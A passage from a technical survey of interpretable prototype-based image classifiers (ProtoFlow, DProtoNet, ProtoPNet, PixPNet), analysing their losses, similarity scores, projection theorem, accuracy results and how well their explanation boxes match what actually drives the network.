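The loss includes a term that rewards distance between prototypes of the same class, measured by the squared Hellinger distance. This is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In high-dimensional spaces, it is close to 1 for almost any two Gaussians, so training has almost no room to increase it. For example, if two Gaussians have unit variance and their means differ by 1 in each of 3,072 coordinates, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, their squared Hellinger distance is $1-e^{-384}$, which rounds to 1 in standard floating-point arithmetic. Carmichael and colleagues rescale the formula by the number of dimensions, which gives $1-e^{-1/8}$, or about 0.12, so training can still push the two apart.

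The rescaling did not prevent redundancy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, Carmichael and colleagues could delete about 90 percent of the prototypes and lose less than 0.2 points of accuracy. On MNIST, however, deleting 54 percent lowered accuracy by about three points.

ProtoFlow reached 99.36 percent accuracy on MNIST, 91.54 on CIFAR-10 and 69.80 on CIFAR-100. Its results on both CIFAR sets were better than those of earlier flow-based classifiers. On CIFAR-10 it also did better than ProtoVAE, which reached 84.6 percent, but a large classifier without prototypes had already reached 99.5. Carmichael and colleagues also cite 84.9 percent for ProtoPNet on CIFAR-10, while Gautam and colleagues had measured 67.8 with their small encoder, so rankings of these models depend heavily on the backbone.

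ProtoFlow did much worse at telling similar species apart. On CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, its accuracy was 50.58 percent, compared with 76.42 percent for ProtoPNet. The comparison is uneven because ProtoFlow received 64 by 64 pixel images and ProtoPNet received 224 by 224 pixel images. But the resolution limit is also a practical drawback of the method, since Carmichael and colleagues had no pretrained flow that accepted larger images.

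### What an exact inverse leaves open

Exact inversion guarantees that a picture matches the chosen point, but different points in a prototype's distribution can produce very different pictures. Carmichael and colleagues trained ProtoFlow on CIFAR-10 with and without a loss term that penalises different outputs for two distorted versions of the same image. With the term, the means decoded to good-looking pictures, but samples from the same distributions were noise unless drawn close to the mean. Without it, the means were blurry, but the samples looked like real members of the class, and the codes of real images lay much closer to the means. A good-looking mean can therefore be a poor guide to the images that the prototype covers, which is a problem for every method that shows a prototype as one picture.

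The picture also doesn't show why an image counts as similar. Suppose a prototype has its mean at $(0,0)$, with a spread of 0.1 along the first coordinate and 10 along the second. An image at $(0,5)$ fits it well, because 5 is only half a spread. An image at $(0.5,0)$ is a tenth as far from the mean in Euclidean distance but lies five spreads away, so its density is far lower. The decoded mean shows neither spread, so a person looking at the picture can't tell which differences have little effect on the classification.

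Carmichael and colleagues raise this problem themselves with the example of a blue jay, which might stand for a colour, a shape or a texture. They propose drawing many samples. If every sample is blue but the shapes vary, colour is the natural guess, but it is still a guess because the samples could just as easily share a background. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in networks that compare image parts, where a match does not show whether shape, colour or texture produced it.

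ProtoFlow also includes a method for finding the important parts of an image. It pastes one small patch at a time into the average of all training images and measures how likely the result is under the prototype. Carmichael and colleagues call the method approximate and post hoc, because it treats the patches as independent while the network encodes the image as a whole.

### Drawing the explanation with a separate module

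In *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier prototype networks lose accuracy because their prototypes must take a form that people can display. Their network, DProtoNet, separates classification from explanation. It drops this requirement and uses another module to display the prototypes.

DProtoNet's backbone outputs a 7 by 7 grid with 512 numbers at each position. The network multiplies this grid by each of 720 random masks and averages each result over the positions, which gives 720 vectors per image. Prototypes are vectors of the same kind. During training, the network regularly replaces each prototype with an average of the best-matching vectors from up to 40 distorted copies of a training image. To classify an image, it passes the best match score for each prototype to a linear layer, much as ProtoPNet does.

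The loss pulls each image towards a prototype of its own class and pushes it away from prototypes of other classes. Unlike the losses of ProtoVAE and ProtoFlow, it has no term that keeps prototypes of the same class apart.

To display a prototype, the decoder learns a mask that selects which regions of the prototype's source training image to keep. It adjusts the mask to reduce both the change in the matched vector and the amount of the image left visible. It repeats this with ten masks, from 6 by 6 to 15 by 15 cells, and adds them into a heat map. A second heat map, made the same way, marks the matching region of the new image.

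On CUB-200-2011, DProtoNet scored 80.9 percent with a ResNet-50 backbone, which scored 81.2 without prototypes. With two other backbones, it scored slightly higher than the backbone alone. On photographs of cars and on two medical data sets, it scored either above its backbones or within about half a point of them.

The heat maps are post hoc explanations. Peng and colleagues give a proof that regions with a larger contribution receive higher mask values, but it assumes that the contributions of separate regions add up. In a deep network they often don't, for instance if an eye counts only next to a beak of the right shape. In one test, Peng and colleagues restored an image's pixels in the order given by the heat map and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. With ResNet-50, DProtoNet scored 0.709 and the best competing method 0.391. However, the masks are fitted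 to preserve the network's response, so this test favours them. Overlap with the actual bird is a more independent measure, and on it DProtoNet led ProtoPNet only slightly, by 0.391 to 0.373, though the lead was larger with another backbone.

The three designs therefore connect a prototype to its picture in different ways:

| Model | Prototype | Picture | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoVAE | A point | The decoder's output | An approximation of unknown accuracy |
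| ProtoFlow | A Gaussian distribution | The inverse of its mean or of samples | Exact for the chosen point |
| DProtoNet | An average of vectors from a training image | A heat map on that image | A real image, with an estimate of the region that matters |

One way to measure ProtoVAE's approximation would be to encode each decoded prototype again and see how far it lands from the original point.

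### Decodable prototypes since 2024

Recent work mostly refines the autoencoder designs. *PRECISe* (2024) keeps almost all of the 2018 architecture but changes the training to suit small or unbalanced data sets. ProtoDistVAE, introduced in *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), extends ProtoVAE to detect inputs unlike the training data. It replaces the linear layer with the distance to the nearest prototype of each class, so a prototype can no longer support a class other than its own. ProtoGMVAE, by Blanchard and colleagues, uses a true Gaussian mixture, which is a single distribution with several components. An image then needs to fit only one component well, which should weaken the pull towards points between prototypes.

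The idea has also spread to other kinds of data. *ProtoX-AD* (2026) detects anomalies in time series and explains its score for a new series by decoding the nearest prototype. *ProtoSemImage* (2026) classifies documents converted to images, and its prototypes are learned images that a person can inspect directly.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, could produce much sharper pictures than a VAE, but so far they have served related purposes. *Patronus* (Weng, Feragen and Bigdeli, 2025) combines one with a prototype network to explain how images are generated, rather than to classify them. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) uses one to reconstruct images from maps of prototype activity, in a study of the brain's visual cortex. *Can Synthetic Images Serve as Effective and Efficient Class Prototypes?* (2025) creates the image before the prototype. A diffusion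 model generates an image from a description of the class, and the encoding of that image becomes the prototype.

None of these three decodes prototypes that a classifier has learned. If a diffusion decoder did, it could generate realistic feathers even when the prototype contained no information about feathers. A sharp image would therefore be even weaker evidence of what the classifier uses than it is with a VAE.

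Decoding has worked best on digits, doodles and other simple images. For detailed photographs, most researchers have instead shown prototypes as patches of training images. Elhadri and colleagues, who surveyed 53 papers on part-prototype models from 2019 to 2025, describe this as the normal way to show a prototype.

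## ProtoPNet: comparing image patches with prototypical parts

ProtoPNet needs no decoder because every prototype in the finished network is an exact copy of a latent patch from a training photograph. To see what a prototype stands for, a person looks at the part of the photograph that the patch came from. Chen and colleagues presented ProtoPNet at NeurIPS in 2019 and tested it mainly on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species that later proved difficult for ProtoFlow. On this dataset, a prototype usually corresponds to part of a bird, such as a head or a wing.

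### From a photograph to a species

The backbone consists of the convolutional layers of a standard image classifier (VGG, ResNet or DenseNet), followed by two new layers. The standard layers start with filters learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The second new layer maps every value to the range from 0 to 1. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the backbone outputs the 7 by 7 grid of latent patches described earlier.

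Each species has ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 in total. A prototype is a vector of the same length as a latent patch. The network classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. It computes the squared distance $d$ between every prototype and every latent patch, 98,000 distances in all.
2. It converts each distance into a similarity, $\log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the result finite when $d$ is zero. The 49 similarities for one prototype form its activation map.
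3. It keeps only the highest value in each activation map. This is the prototype's similarity score.
4. The last layer multiplies the 2,000 similarity scores by its weights and adds up the products separately for each species. A softmax turns the 200 totals, called logits, into probabilities.

For prototype $\mathbf p_j$, steps 1 to 3 amount to

$$g_j=\max_{\mathbf z\in\text{patches}}\ \log\frac{\|\mathbf z-\mathbf p_j\|^2+1}{\|\mathbf z-\mathbf p_j\|^2+\epsilon}$$

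Taking the maximum discards the location and number of matches, so a head scores the same anywhere in the grid, and two matching wings count no more than one. Several prototypes can also match the same patch. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the three prototypes closest to a photograph of a cardinal are all heads, and all three match the cardinal's head. They reasonably present this as a sign that the latent space groups patches by body part, but it also means that the head counts three times in the cardinal's total.

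### A prototype is a special kind of unit

An ordinary unit in a convolutional layer multiplies the numbers in a patch by the numbers in its filter and adds up the products (the inner product). In *Similarity or distance?*, a question on the PyTorch forum, a reader of ProtoPNet's official code could not see why the prototype layer contains the same operation. The code uses it as one part of the squared distance:

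$$\|\mathbf z-\mathbf p\|^2=\|\mathbf z\|^2-2\,\mathbf z\cdot\mathbf p+\|\mathbf p\|^2$$

For a patch $(0.2, 0.9)$ and a prototype $(0.3, 0.8)$, the three terms are 0.85, −1.56 and 0.73, which add up to a squared distance of 0.02. The inner product alone would be a poor measure of resemblance. For this prototype, it is 0.73 with an identical patch but 1.1 with the more distant patch $(1, 1)$. The squared distance is zero only for the identical patch.

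Each prototype therefore belongs to a unit in the sense of Network Dissection, with its own 7 by 7 map. Bau and colleagues took units whose filters had been learned freely and searched for a concept that matched each one. Chen and colleagues instead set each filter equal to a latent patch from the training set. The unit then has a known example that produces its highest possible response, but a person still has to work out which concept the example shows.

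### How steep the similarity score is

Chen and colleagues report several similarity scores for two test photographs, one of a red-bellied woodpecker and one of a clay-coloured sparrow. Solving the formula for $d$ gives the squared distances that produced these scores. The table assumes $\epsilon=0.0001$, and its last column gives the points the prototype would lose if the patch moved a further 0.001 away.

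| Photograph | Prototype | Similarity score | Squared distance | Loss for an extra 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker | Head of the same species | 6.499 | 0.0014 | 0.51 |
| Woodpecker | Wing of the same species | 4.392 | 0.012 | 0.08 |
| Sparrow | Head of the same species | 3.954 | 0.019 | 0.05 |
| Sparrow | Head of a Brewer's sparrow | 1.447 | 0.31 | 0.002 |

The assumed value of $\epsilon$ is not critical. The highest possible score is $\log(1/\epsilon)$, so a score of 6.499 requires $\epsilon$ to be below about 0.0015. Any value smaller than 0.0001 would change the distances in the table by at most about 7 percent.

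The woodpecker's head scores about one and a half times as high as its wing, although its squared distance is only a ninth of the wing's. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the formula as $\log\big(\frac{1}{d+\epsilon}+1\big)$ to reduce rounding errors. This version is almost identical to the original, and its shape is easier to see. When $d$ is small but still well above $\epsilon$, the score is roughly $-\log d$, so each halving of the squared distance adds about 0.7 points. Tiny differences between very close patches can therefore affect the total more than large differences between distant ones.

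All four distances are also small compared with the largest possible distance in the latent space. If each patch has 128 numbers between 0 and 1, the squared distance can be as large as 128. The weakest match in the table has a squared distance of 0.31, so its numbers differ from the prototype's by only about 0.05 each. Training sets the scale of the space, so a score of 4 can mean different degrees of resemblance in different networks.

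The score approaches zero at large distances and is about 0.05 at a squared distance of 20. A distant prototype therefore contributes very little, unlike in the 2018 autoencoder, and a species needs close matches to reach a high total.

A species can score several points even when all ten of its prototypes match the image weakly. In the diagram that shows the sparrow, Chen and colleagues give a total of 27.895 for the clay-coloured sparrow and between 4.7 and 5.7 for four unrelated species, including the black-footed albatross. If the other weights are close to zero, a total of 5 corresponds to about half a point from each of a species' ten prototypes, which is the score at a squared distance of about 1.5. A total of 5 therefore seems to be a background level in this network rather than evidence of an albatross.

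The logarithm is a design choice, and one reviewer of the paper by Chen and colleagues asked how much the distance measure mattered. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) notes that some later models use cosine similarity, which can improve accuracy. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) treats the similarity measure as replaceable, but always follows it with a linear layer that adds up the evidence.

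### The scoring sheet for a woodpecker

Chen and colleagues show the explanation for the woodpecker as a scoring sheet. It prints three of the ten prototypes for the correct species and three for the red-cockaded woodpecker, a similar bird:

| Species | Similarity score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied (head) | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied (wing) | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
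| Red-bellied (third prototype) | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| **Red-bellied, total** | | | **32.736** |
| Red-cockaded (first prototype) | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded (second prototype) | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded (third prototype) | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
| **Red-cockaded, total** | | | **16.886** |

The weights differ little, so the points follow the similarity scores closely. The correct species scores 15.85 points more than the red-cockaded woodpecker, which makes it about 7.6 million times as probable after the softmax.

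The six printed rows, which are all a person would actually read, account for about 10 points of this lead, or less than two thirds of it. The other 5.9 points come from rows that the figure leaves out, so a reader who wants the full calculation needs at least all ten rows for each species. Those rows are available because the network already computes them.

Another reviewer of the work by Chen and colleagues asked whether the similarity scores relate meaningfully to the confidence of the prediction. Part of the answer is that probabilities depend only on the differences between the species' total points, so a very close match doesn't guarantee a confident prediction. If the red-cockaded woodpecker had also reached 32.736 points, the network would have given the two species equal probabilities, even though the similarity score for the head would still have been 6.499.

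Chen and colleagues compare the scoring sheet with attention models, which highlight the regions of an image that influence the answer and might mark the woodpecker's head. ProtoPNet also marks a region, but it adds the training example that the region resembles and the points that the resemblance added to the score. Chen and colleagues object that searching a trained network for the images that most strongly activate a filter, and calling those images prototypes, would be a post hoc explanation.

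The numbers in the sheet are exact, but the box around the woodpecker's head depends on a further step that maps a latent patch back to pixels. It is also unclear how well a high score matches human judgement, since *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) reports that ordinary JPEG compression can drastically lower the scores of patches that look unchanged.

### Stage one: shaping the latent space

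Training has three stages, which can be repeated. In the first, Chen and colleagues adjust the backbone and the prototypes together while keeping the last layer fixed. The loss has three terms:

$$\text{CrsEnt}+\lambda_1\,\text{Clst}+\lambda_2\,\text{Sep}$$

The first is the usual cross-entropy. The other two are the cluster cost and the separation cost, both averaged over the $n$ training images:

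$$\text{Clst}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \min_{\mathbf p_j\in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{\mathbf z}\|\mathbf z-\mathbf p_j\|^2\qquad \text{Sep}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \min_{\mathbf p_j\notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{\mathbf z}\|\mathbf z-\mathbf p_j\|^2$$

Here $\mathbf z$ runs over the 49 latent patches of image $i$, and $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for its correct species. The cluster cost is small when every image has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own species. The separation cost has a minus sign, so training reduces it by increasing the distance to the nearest prototype of any other species. If a sparrow photograph's closest match is at 0.019 among its own species' prototypes and at 0.31 among all others, the photograph contributes 0.019 to the first sum and −0.31 to the second.

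The cluster cost resembles $R_2$ in the 2018 autoencoder, which kept every image near some prototype, but it works on patches and counts only prototypes of the image's own species. ProtoPNet has no counterpart to $R_1$, which kept every prototype near some image, so nine of a species' ten prototypes can lie far from all its photographs without increasing the cluster cost. The cross-entropy does draw them closer, since every match with a prototype of the correct species raises that species' score, but the effect is weak for distant prototypes because the similarity curve is almost flat there.

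For each photograph, the separation cost counts only the closest pair of a patch and a prototype from another species. A second patch that is almost as close has no effect until it becomes the closest. Chen and colleagues describe the cost more broadly, writing that it encourages "every latent patch" to stay away from the prototypes of other species. Over many training steps, the result may be similar.

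During the first pass through this stage, the last layer gives each prototype a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for each of the other 199. If a prototype has a similarity score of 3, its own species gains 3 points and every other species loses 1.5. According to Chen and colleagues, these weights are meant to penalize false matches. A photograph of a sparrow that resembles an albatross prototype loses points for "sparrow", which increases the cross-entropy, so training makes the photograph and the prototype less similar.

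The negative weights contribute less to this than they seem to. Let $S_k$ be the sum of the ten similarity scores for species $k$, and $S$ the sum of all 2,000. The total for species $k$ is then

$$S_k-0.5\,(S-S_k)=1.5\,S_k-0.5\,S$$

The last term is the same for every species, so it cancels in the softmax. Weights of 1 and −0.5 therefore give the same probabilities as weights of 1.5 and 0. In either case, a match with an albatross prototype makes "sparrow" less probable, because the probabilities must add up to one. The fixed weights and the assignment of each prototype to one species matter in this stage because they tie the prototypes to the species from the start, unlike in the 2018 network.

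### Stage two: copying real patches

After the first stage, a prototype is a free point in latent space, and no photograph need contain a patch exactly like it. Projection replaces it with the nearest latent patch from the training photographs of the same species:

$$\mathbf p_j\leftarrow\arg\min_{\mathbf z\in Z_j}\|\mathbf z-\mathbf p_j\|$$

$Z_j$ contains every latent patch of every training photograph of that species, so 30 photographs would give $30\times49=1{,}470$ candidates. Although the search covers the whole training set, Chen and colleagues point out that it takes no more computation than an ordinary pass through the network. *ProtoPNet*, the code package by Chen, Li and colleagues, trains on distorted copies of the photographs but projects onto the originals, so the displayed patch is undistorted.

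The main uncertainty about the pictures in the 2018 network was whether the prototypes lay close enough to real codes. Projection removes this uncertainty by giving each prototype a source photograph and a known position in that photograph's grid.

Elhadri and colleagues give three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the last layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the architecture. The third depends on what the network learns in training, because projection guarantees only that each prototype comes from the training data, and it could come from a meaningless part of an image, such as a patch of sky.

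Chen and colleagues looked for the training and test patches closest to three prototypes. For one prototype, these were all heads of black-footed albatrosses; for another, yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers; and for the third, the feet of a gull. They state that a prototype's nearest patches generally show the same part of the same species. When the nearest patches come from several species, the prototype usually shows background and can be removed from the network. The automatic test for such prototypes checks only the species of the nearest patches, so it could miss a background typical of one species, such as open sea behind an albatross.

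### What the projection theorem guarantees

Moving 2,000 prototypes could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that limits the damage for photographs that the network classified correctly before projection. It has a free parameter $\delta$ between 0 and 1 and makes these assumptions:

- For each prototype, the photograph's nearest latent patch is the same before and after projection.
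- Each prototype of the correct species starts at a distance of at most $\sqrt{1-\delta}$ from its nearest patch and moves by at most $\sqrt{1+\delta}-1$ times that distance.
- Each prototype of a wrong species moves by at most $\theta$ times its distance from its nearest patch, minus $\sqrt\epsilon$, where $\theta$ is the smaller of $\sqrt{1+\delta}-1$ and $1-1/\sqrt{2-\delta}$.
- Every species has the same number of prototypes, $m'$, with a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for all others.

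Under these assumptions, the correct species' logit falls, and any wrong species' logit rises, by at most

$$\Delta_{\max}=m'\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

If the two highest logits are at least $2\Delta_{\max}$ apart, the prediction stays the same.

With ten prototypes per species, $\Delta_{\max}$ peaks at 8.1 when $\delta=0.5$ and falls towards 6.9 at either end of the range of $\delta$. The theorem therefore requires a gap of about 14 to 16 points between the top two logits. The woodpecker's lead of 15.85 over the red-cockaded species is within this range, so even a photograph that the network classifies with near certainty may not qualify. Chen and colleagues summarise the theorem as covering predictions made "with some confidence", which understates the requirement.

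The bound is looser than necessary, though. At $\delta=0.1$, no prototype may move by more than about 5 percent of its distance to the photograph's nearest patch. By the triangle inequality, that distance also changes by at most about 5 percent, so its square changes by at most about 10 percent and the similarity score by at most about 0.1. Ten prototypes can thus shift a species' logit by about 1 point, and a lead of about 2 is enough to protect the prediction. The published formula requires 14.7 in the same case because it adds two worst cases that cannot occur at once.

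It is less clear whether prototypes move so little. The permitted movement is a fraction of the prototype's distance from the photograph's own patch, so it is smallest for the closest matches. In the finished network, the woodpecker's head is about 0.037 from a prototype. If a patch were that close to a prototype before projection, the prototype could move by only 0.002 with $\delta=0.1$. Chen and colleagues rely on the cluster cost to keep the movements small, but that cost applies only to the closest prototype for each photograph. A prototype that is never the closest could be far from any patch.

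The assumption about the weights does not hold at the first projection, when the weights to other species are still −0.5. However, weights of 1 and −0.5 give the same probabilities as 1.5 and 0, so the theorem applies with all the differences multiplied by 1.5, and the required lead becomes about 21 to 24 points. If the training cycle is repeated, the last layer has thousands of different learned weights at the next projection, and no single factor corrects for them.

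The theorem is best read as showing that projection does little harm when it moves the prototypes only slightly. It gives no estimate of how many photographs meet its conditions. Measuring accuracy immediately before and after projection shows more directly how much harm projection does in practice.

### Stage three: fitting the last layer

In the third stage, Chen and colleagues freeze the backbone and the prototypes and adjust only the last layer's weights. Since the backbone no longer changes, the prototypes remain exact copies of training patches. The stage minimises

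$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{CrsEnt}_i+\lambda\sum_{k}\ \sum_{\mathbf p_j\notin P_k}\big|w^{(k,j)}\big|$$

where $w^{(k,j)}$ is the weight that links prototype $j$ to species $k$. The last layer has 400,000 weights. The penalty applies to the 398,000 that link a prototype to a species other than its own, and pushes them from −0.5 towards zero. The problem is convex, which means that it has no false minima in which the search could get stuck.

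The aim is to reduce the "negative reasoning process". Moving the weights to zero need not reduce accuracy, because the network could reach weights of 1.5 and 0 without changing any probability. The penalty discourages weights that count more heavily against some species than others. For example, a prototype of a long bill might count strongly against sparrows but hardly at all against herons. According to Chen and colleagues, this stage improves accuracy further.

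The procedure does not require any weight to be positive. The weights between a prototype and its own species start at 1 and carry no penalty, and the six in the woodpecker example ended between 1.046 and 1.180. The weights to other species end near zero but can be positive or negative. A prototype could still support the wrong class, as one did in the 2018 network, but this is much less likely in ProtoPNet because the first stage trains each prototype with a positive weight for its own species and projection takes a patch from that species. Readers can check the weight in the scoring sheet.

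### Accuracy in 2019

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet with six backbones on photographs cropped to the bird, and compared each with the same type of network without a prototype layer. The figures are percentages of test photographs classified correctly, averaged over three runs:

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Without prototypes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 | +2.9 |
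| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 | −2.1 |

Chen and colleagues call the results comparable, with a loss of at most 3.5 points. The standard deviations are between 0.1 and 0.4 points, so most of the differences are too large to be chance variation between runs. Accuracy rose for both VGG networks but fell for the other four. With prototypes, ResNet-152 misclassifies 22.0% of photographs instead of 18.5%, or about a fifth more. The best network with prototypes is 2.1 points less accurate than the best one without them.

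The reported accuracies are higher than they would be in practice, partly because both the training and test photographs were cropped to boxes that people had drawn around the birds. On full photographs, single ProtoPNets reached 72.7 percent with VGG-19, 74.4 with DenseNet-121 and 75.7 with DenseNet-161. These results are 4.4 to 5.8 points below those on cropped photographs, a larger drop than any caused by the prototype layer.

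Second, *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* criticises ProtoPNet and several of its successors for checking accuracy during training on the test set instead of a separate validation set. If test accuracy influences when training stops or which version of a network is kept, the published result will tend to be a little too high. The size of the effect is unknown, and it may also have raised the results of the networks without prototypes.

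On Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models, the prototype layer changed accuracy by no more than 3 points. All these figures are from 2019. Comparing them with later models requires some care, because *This Looks Better than That* (2024) suggests that researchers may have credited recent gains on the bird dataset to the wrong causes.

### Combining several networks

Chen and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by adding the logits of three ProtoPNets with different backbones. On cropped birds, VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 together reached 84.8 percent accuracy, compared with 80.2 percent for the best of the three alone. On full photographs, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 together reached 80.8 percent, 5.1 percentage points above the best single network. The combined network for cars reached 91.4 percent.

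Chen and colleagues describe these results as on par with some of the best models of the time. That is fair for cropped birds, where the highest figure they list is 85.4 percent, and for cars, where it is 92.8 percent. On full photographs of birds, the best model in their table reached 86.5 percent, almost 6 points higher than ProtoPNet. The comparison with ordinary networks is also uneven because it sets three combined ProtoPNets against single models, and combining three ordinary classifiers would probably improve their results too.

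Adding logits preserves the form of the explanation because each logit is already a sum of similarity scores multiplied by weights. If the three networks' logits for a species are 30, 25 and 28, the combined logit is 83, and its explanation lists the terms from all three networks. An ordinary classifier has no prototype similarity scores to list.

The combined network's sheet is three times as long, however, because each species has 30 prototypes instead of 10, for a total of 6,000. To see why one species scored higher than another, a reader has to compare 60 rows, even if all the weights to other species are zero. One reviewer of the original paper by Chen and colleagues thought people probably look at fewer than ten regions when they identify something, and a single network already uses ten per species.

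The rows are also harder to compare. Each of the three networks has its own backbone and latent space, so a similarity score of 4 may represent a near-perfect match in one and a moderate match in another. Two networks might also match the same wing to different prototypes and count it twice. The addition is still exact, but to interpret the scores, a reader has to understand three learned measures of similarity instead of one.

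## Drawing a latent match on the image

ProtoPNet's scoring sheet for the woodpecker shows each similarity score with a box around part of the bird. A separate step draws the box, and an error in that step would not change any prediction.

### From 49 similarities to a rectangle

Chen and colleagues draw the box in three steps:

1. Enlarge the prototype's 7 by 7 activation map to the size of the photograph, filling in the values between the 49 numbers smoothly.
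2. Keep the pixels whose value is at or above the 95th percentile of the enlarged map.
3. Draw the smallest rectangle that encloses all of them.

The same procedure marks the prototype's own patch on the training photograph that it came from.

On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 5 percent is about 2,500 pixels. The box is roughly 50 pixels wide if they form one compact patch, but it covers almost the whole photograph if they form two patches in opposite corners. The threshold is also relative to each map, so a prototype that matches nothing well still gets a box. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* adds that smoothly enlarging the map makes its 49 numbers look like a separate rating for every pixel.

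The procedure relies on two assumptions. The first is that each latent patch depends only on pixels near the corresponding position in the image. The second is that the latent grid keeps the image's layout, so that the top left patch describes the top left of the image.

### How much of the photograph affects a latent patch

The receptive field of a latent patch is the set of pixels that can affect it. After one layer of 3 by 3 filters, the field is 3 by 3 pixels. A second such layer combines neighbouring outputs of the first, which widens the field to 5 by 5. Pooling layers, which shrink the grid, make the field grow faster. In VGG-16, one of the backbones Chen and colleagues used, the field is 212 pixels wide at the final grid.

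Near the edges, part of that square falls outside the photograph, so a latent patch in VGG-16 depends on an average of 52.5 percent of the image, according to *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*. The average is 70.4 percent for VGG-19. It is 100 percent for the ResNet and DenseNet backbones, so every pixel can affect every latent patch in them, although the box may enclose only a twentieth of the photograph.

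The receptive field contains every pixel that can affect a latent match, but many of those pixels may have almost no effect. The effect of pixels outside the box drawn on the image has to be measured.

### Changing the pixels outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured this on the test photographs of CUB-200-2011. For each photograph, they took the prototype with the highest similarity score and drew its box. They altered only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, each chosen to lower that prototype's score as much as possible. If the score depended only on the pixels inside the box, it would stay the same.

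They tested ProtoPNet and three successors. TesNet uses a different measure of similarity, ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, and ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree. All four had a ResNet-34 backbone, and the figures are averages over three training runs:

| Model | Shift of the box (%) | Drop in similarity score (%) | Rank places lost | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
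|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 |

The shift is 100 percent minus the overlap (intersection over union) of the old and new boxes. The number of rank places lost is the number of additional prototypes from other classes that now score higher than the chosen one.

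In all four models, pixels outside the box can change the match inside it. But the drop in similarity does not rank the models reliably, because they convert distances into scores differently. When a ProtoPNet score of 4 falls by 23.7 percent, the squared distance has grown from 0.019 to 0.050. ProtoTree's score is $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the squared distance, so the same increase would lower it by only 3 percent. This may be why ProtoTree has a small drop in similarity but the largest loss of accuracy.

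The benchmark also measures a worst case, because it searches for the most damaging change to the pixels outside the box. An ordinary change of background might have a much smaller effect. On the other hand, Sacha and colleagues drew their boxes at the 90th percentile instead of ProtoPNet's 95th. Their boxes are larger, which leaves fewer pixels to alter, so ProtoPNet's original boxes would probably do worse.

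### Training with masked images

Sacha and colleagues propose two changes to training that make matches depend less on distant pixels. The first adds a loss term. The network processes each training image twice, the second time with everything hidden except the region where one prototype responds most strongly, and the loss penalises any difference between the two activation maps. The second, random masking, covers up to six rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training images.

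On the bird photographs, the two changes together reduced ProtoPNet's drop in similarity from 23.7 to 1.7 percent and the shift of its box from 24.0 to 8.5 percent. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs hardly changed (76.5 percent). Random masking alone achieved most of the reduction in the similarity drop, bringing it to 5.0 percent, and raised accuracy to 78.6 percent. Masking adds almost nothing to the training time, whereas the second pass through the network adds about 40 percent.

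On Stanford Cars, random masking alone barely changed the drop, from 28.4 to 28.3 percent. Adding the loss term reduced the drop to 1.3 percent, while accuracy stayed at 88 percent. The benefit also depends on the model. ProtoPool barely improved, and ProtoTree's accuracy fell from 82.5 to 72.4 percent, though only at the loss term's highest weight.

The loss term can also stabilise the best match without stabilising the prediction. When Sacha and colleagues used it without random masking on the birds, altering the pixels reduced ProtoPNet's similarity by only 2.9 percent but still lowered its accuracy by 6.8 points, compared with 8.2 points originally.

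### Limiting the receptive field

Masked training reduces the influence of distant pixels but cannot rule it out. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* rules it out by building the backbone from only the earlier layers of a standard network, where receptive fields are still small. The resulting model, PixPNet, computes the exact receptive field of every latent patch and marks that region on the image instead of enlarging the activation map. Each pixel in the heat map takes the highest similarity among all latent patches whose receptive fields contain it.

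Unlike a percentile box, this guarantees that pixels outside the marked region cannot affect the matched patch, so the attack used by Sacha and colleagues could not lower the patch's score.

Smaller regions come at a cost in accuracy. These are PixPNet's results on full photographs from CUB-200-2011:

| Backbone | Average receptive field (% of the image) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, up to the fourth pooling layer | 9.7 | 75.3 |
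| VGG-16, up to the fourth pooling layer | 15.7 | 76.4 |
| VGG-13, up to the fifth pooling layer | 33.5 | 78.1 |
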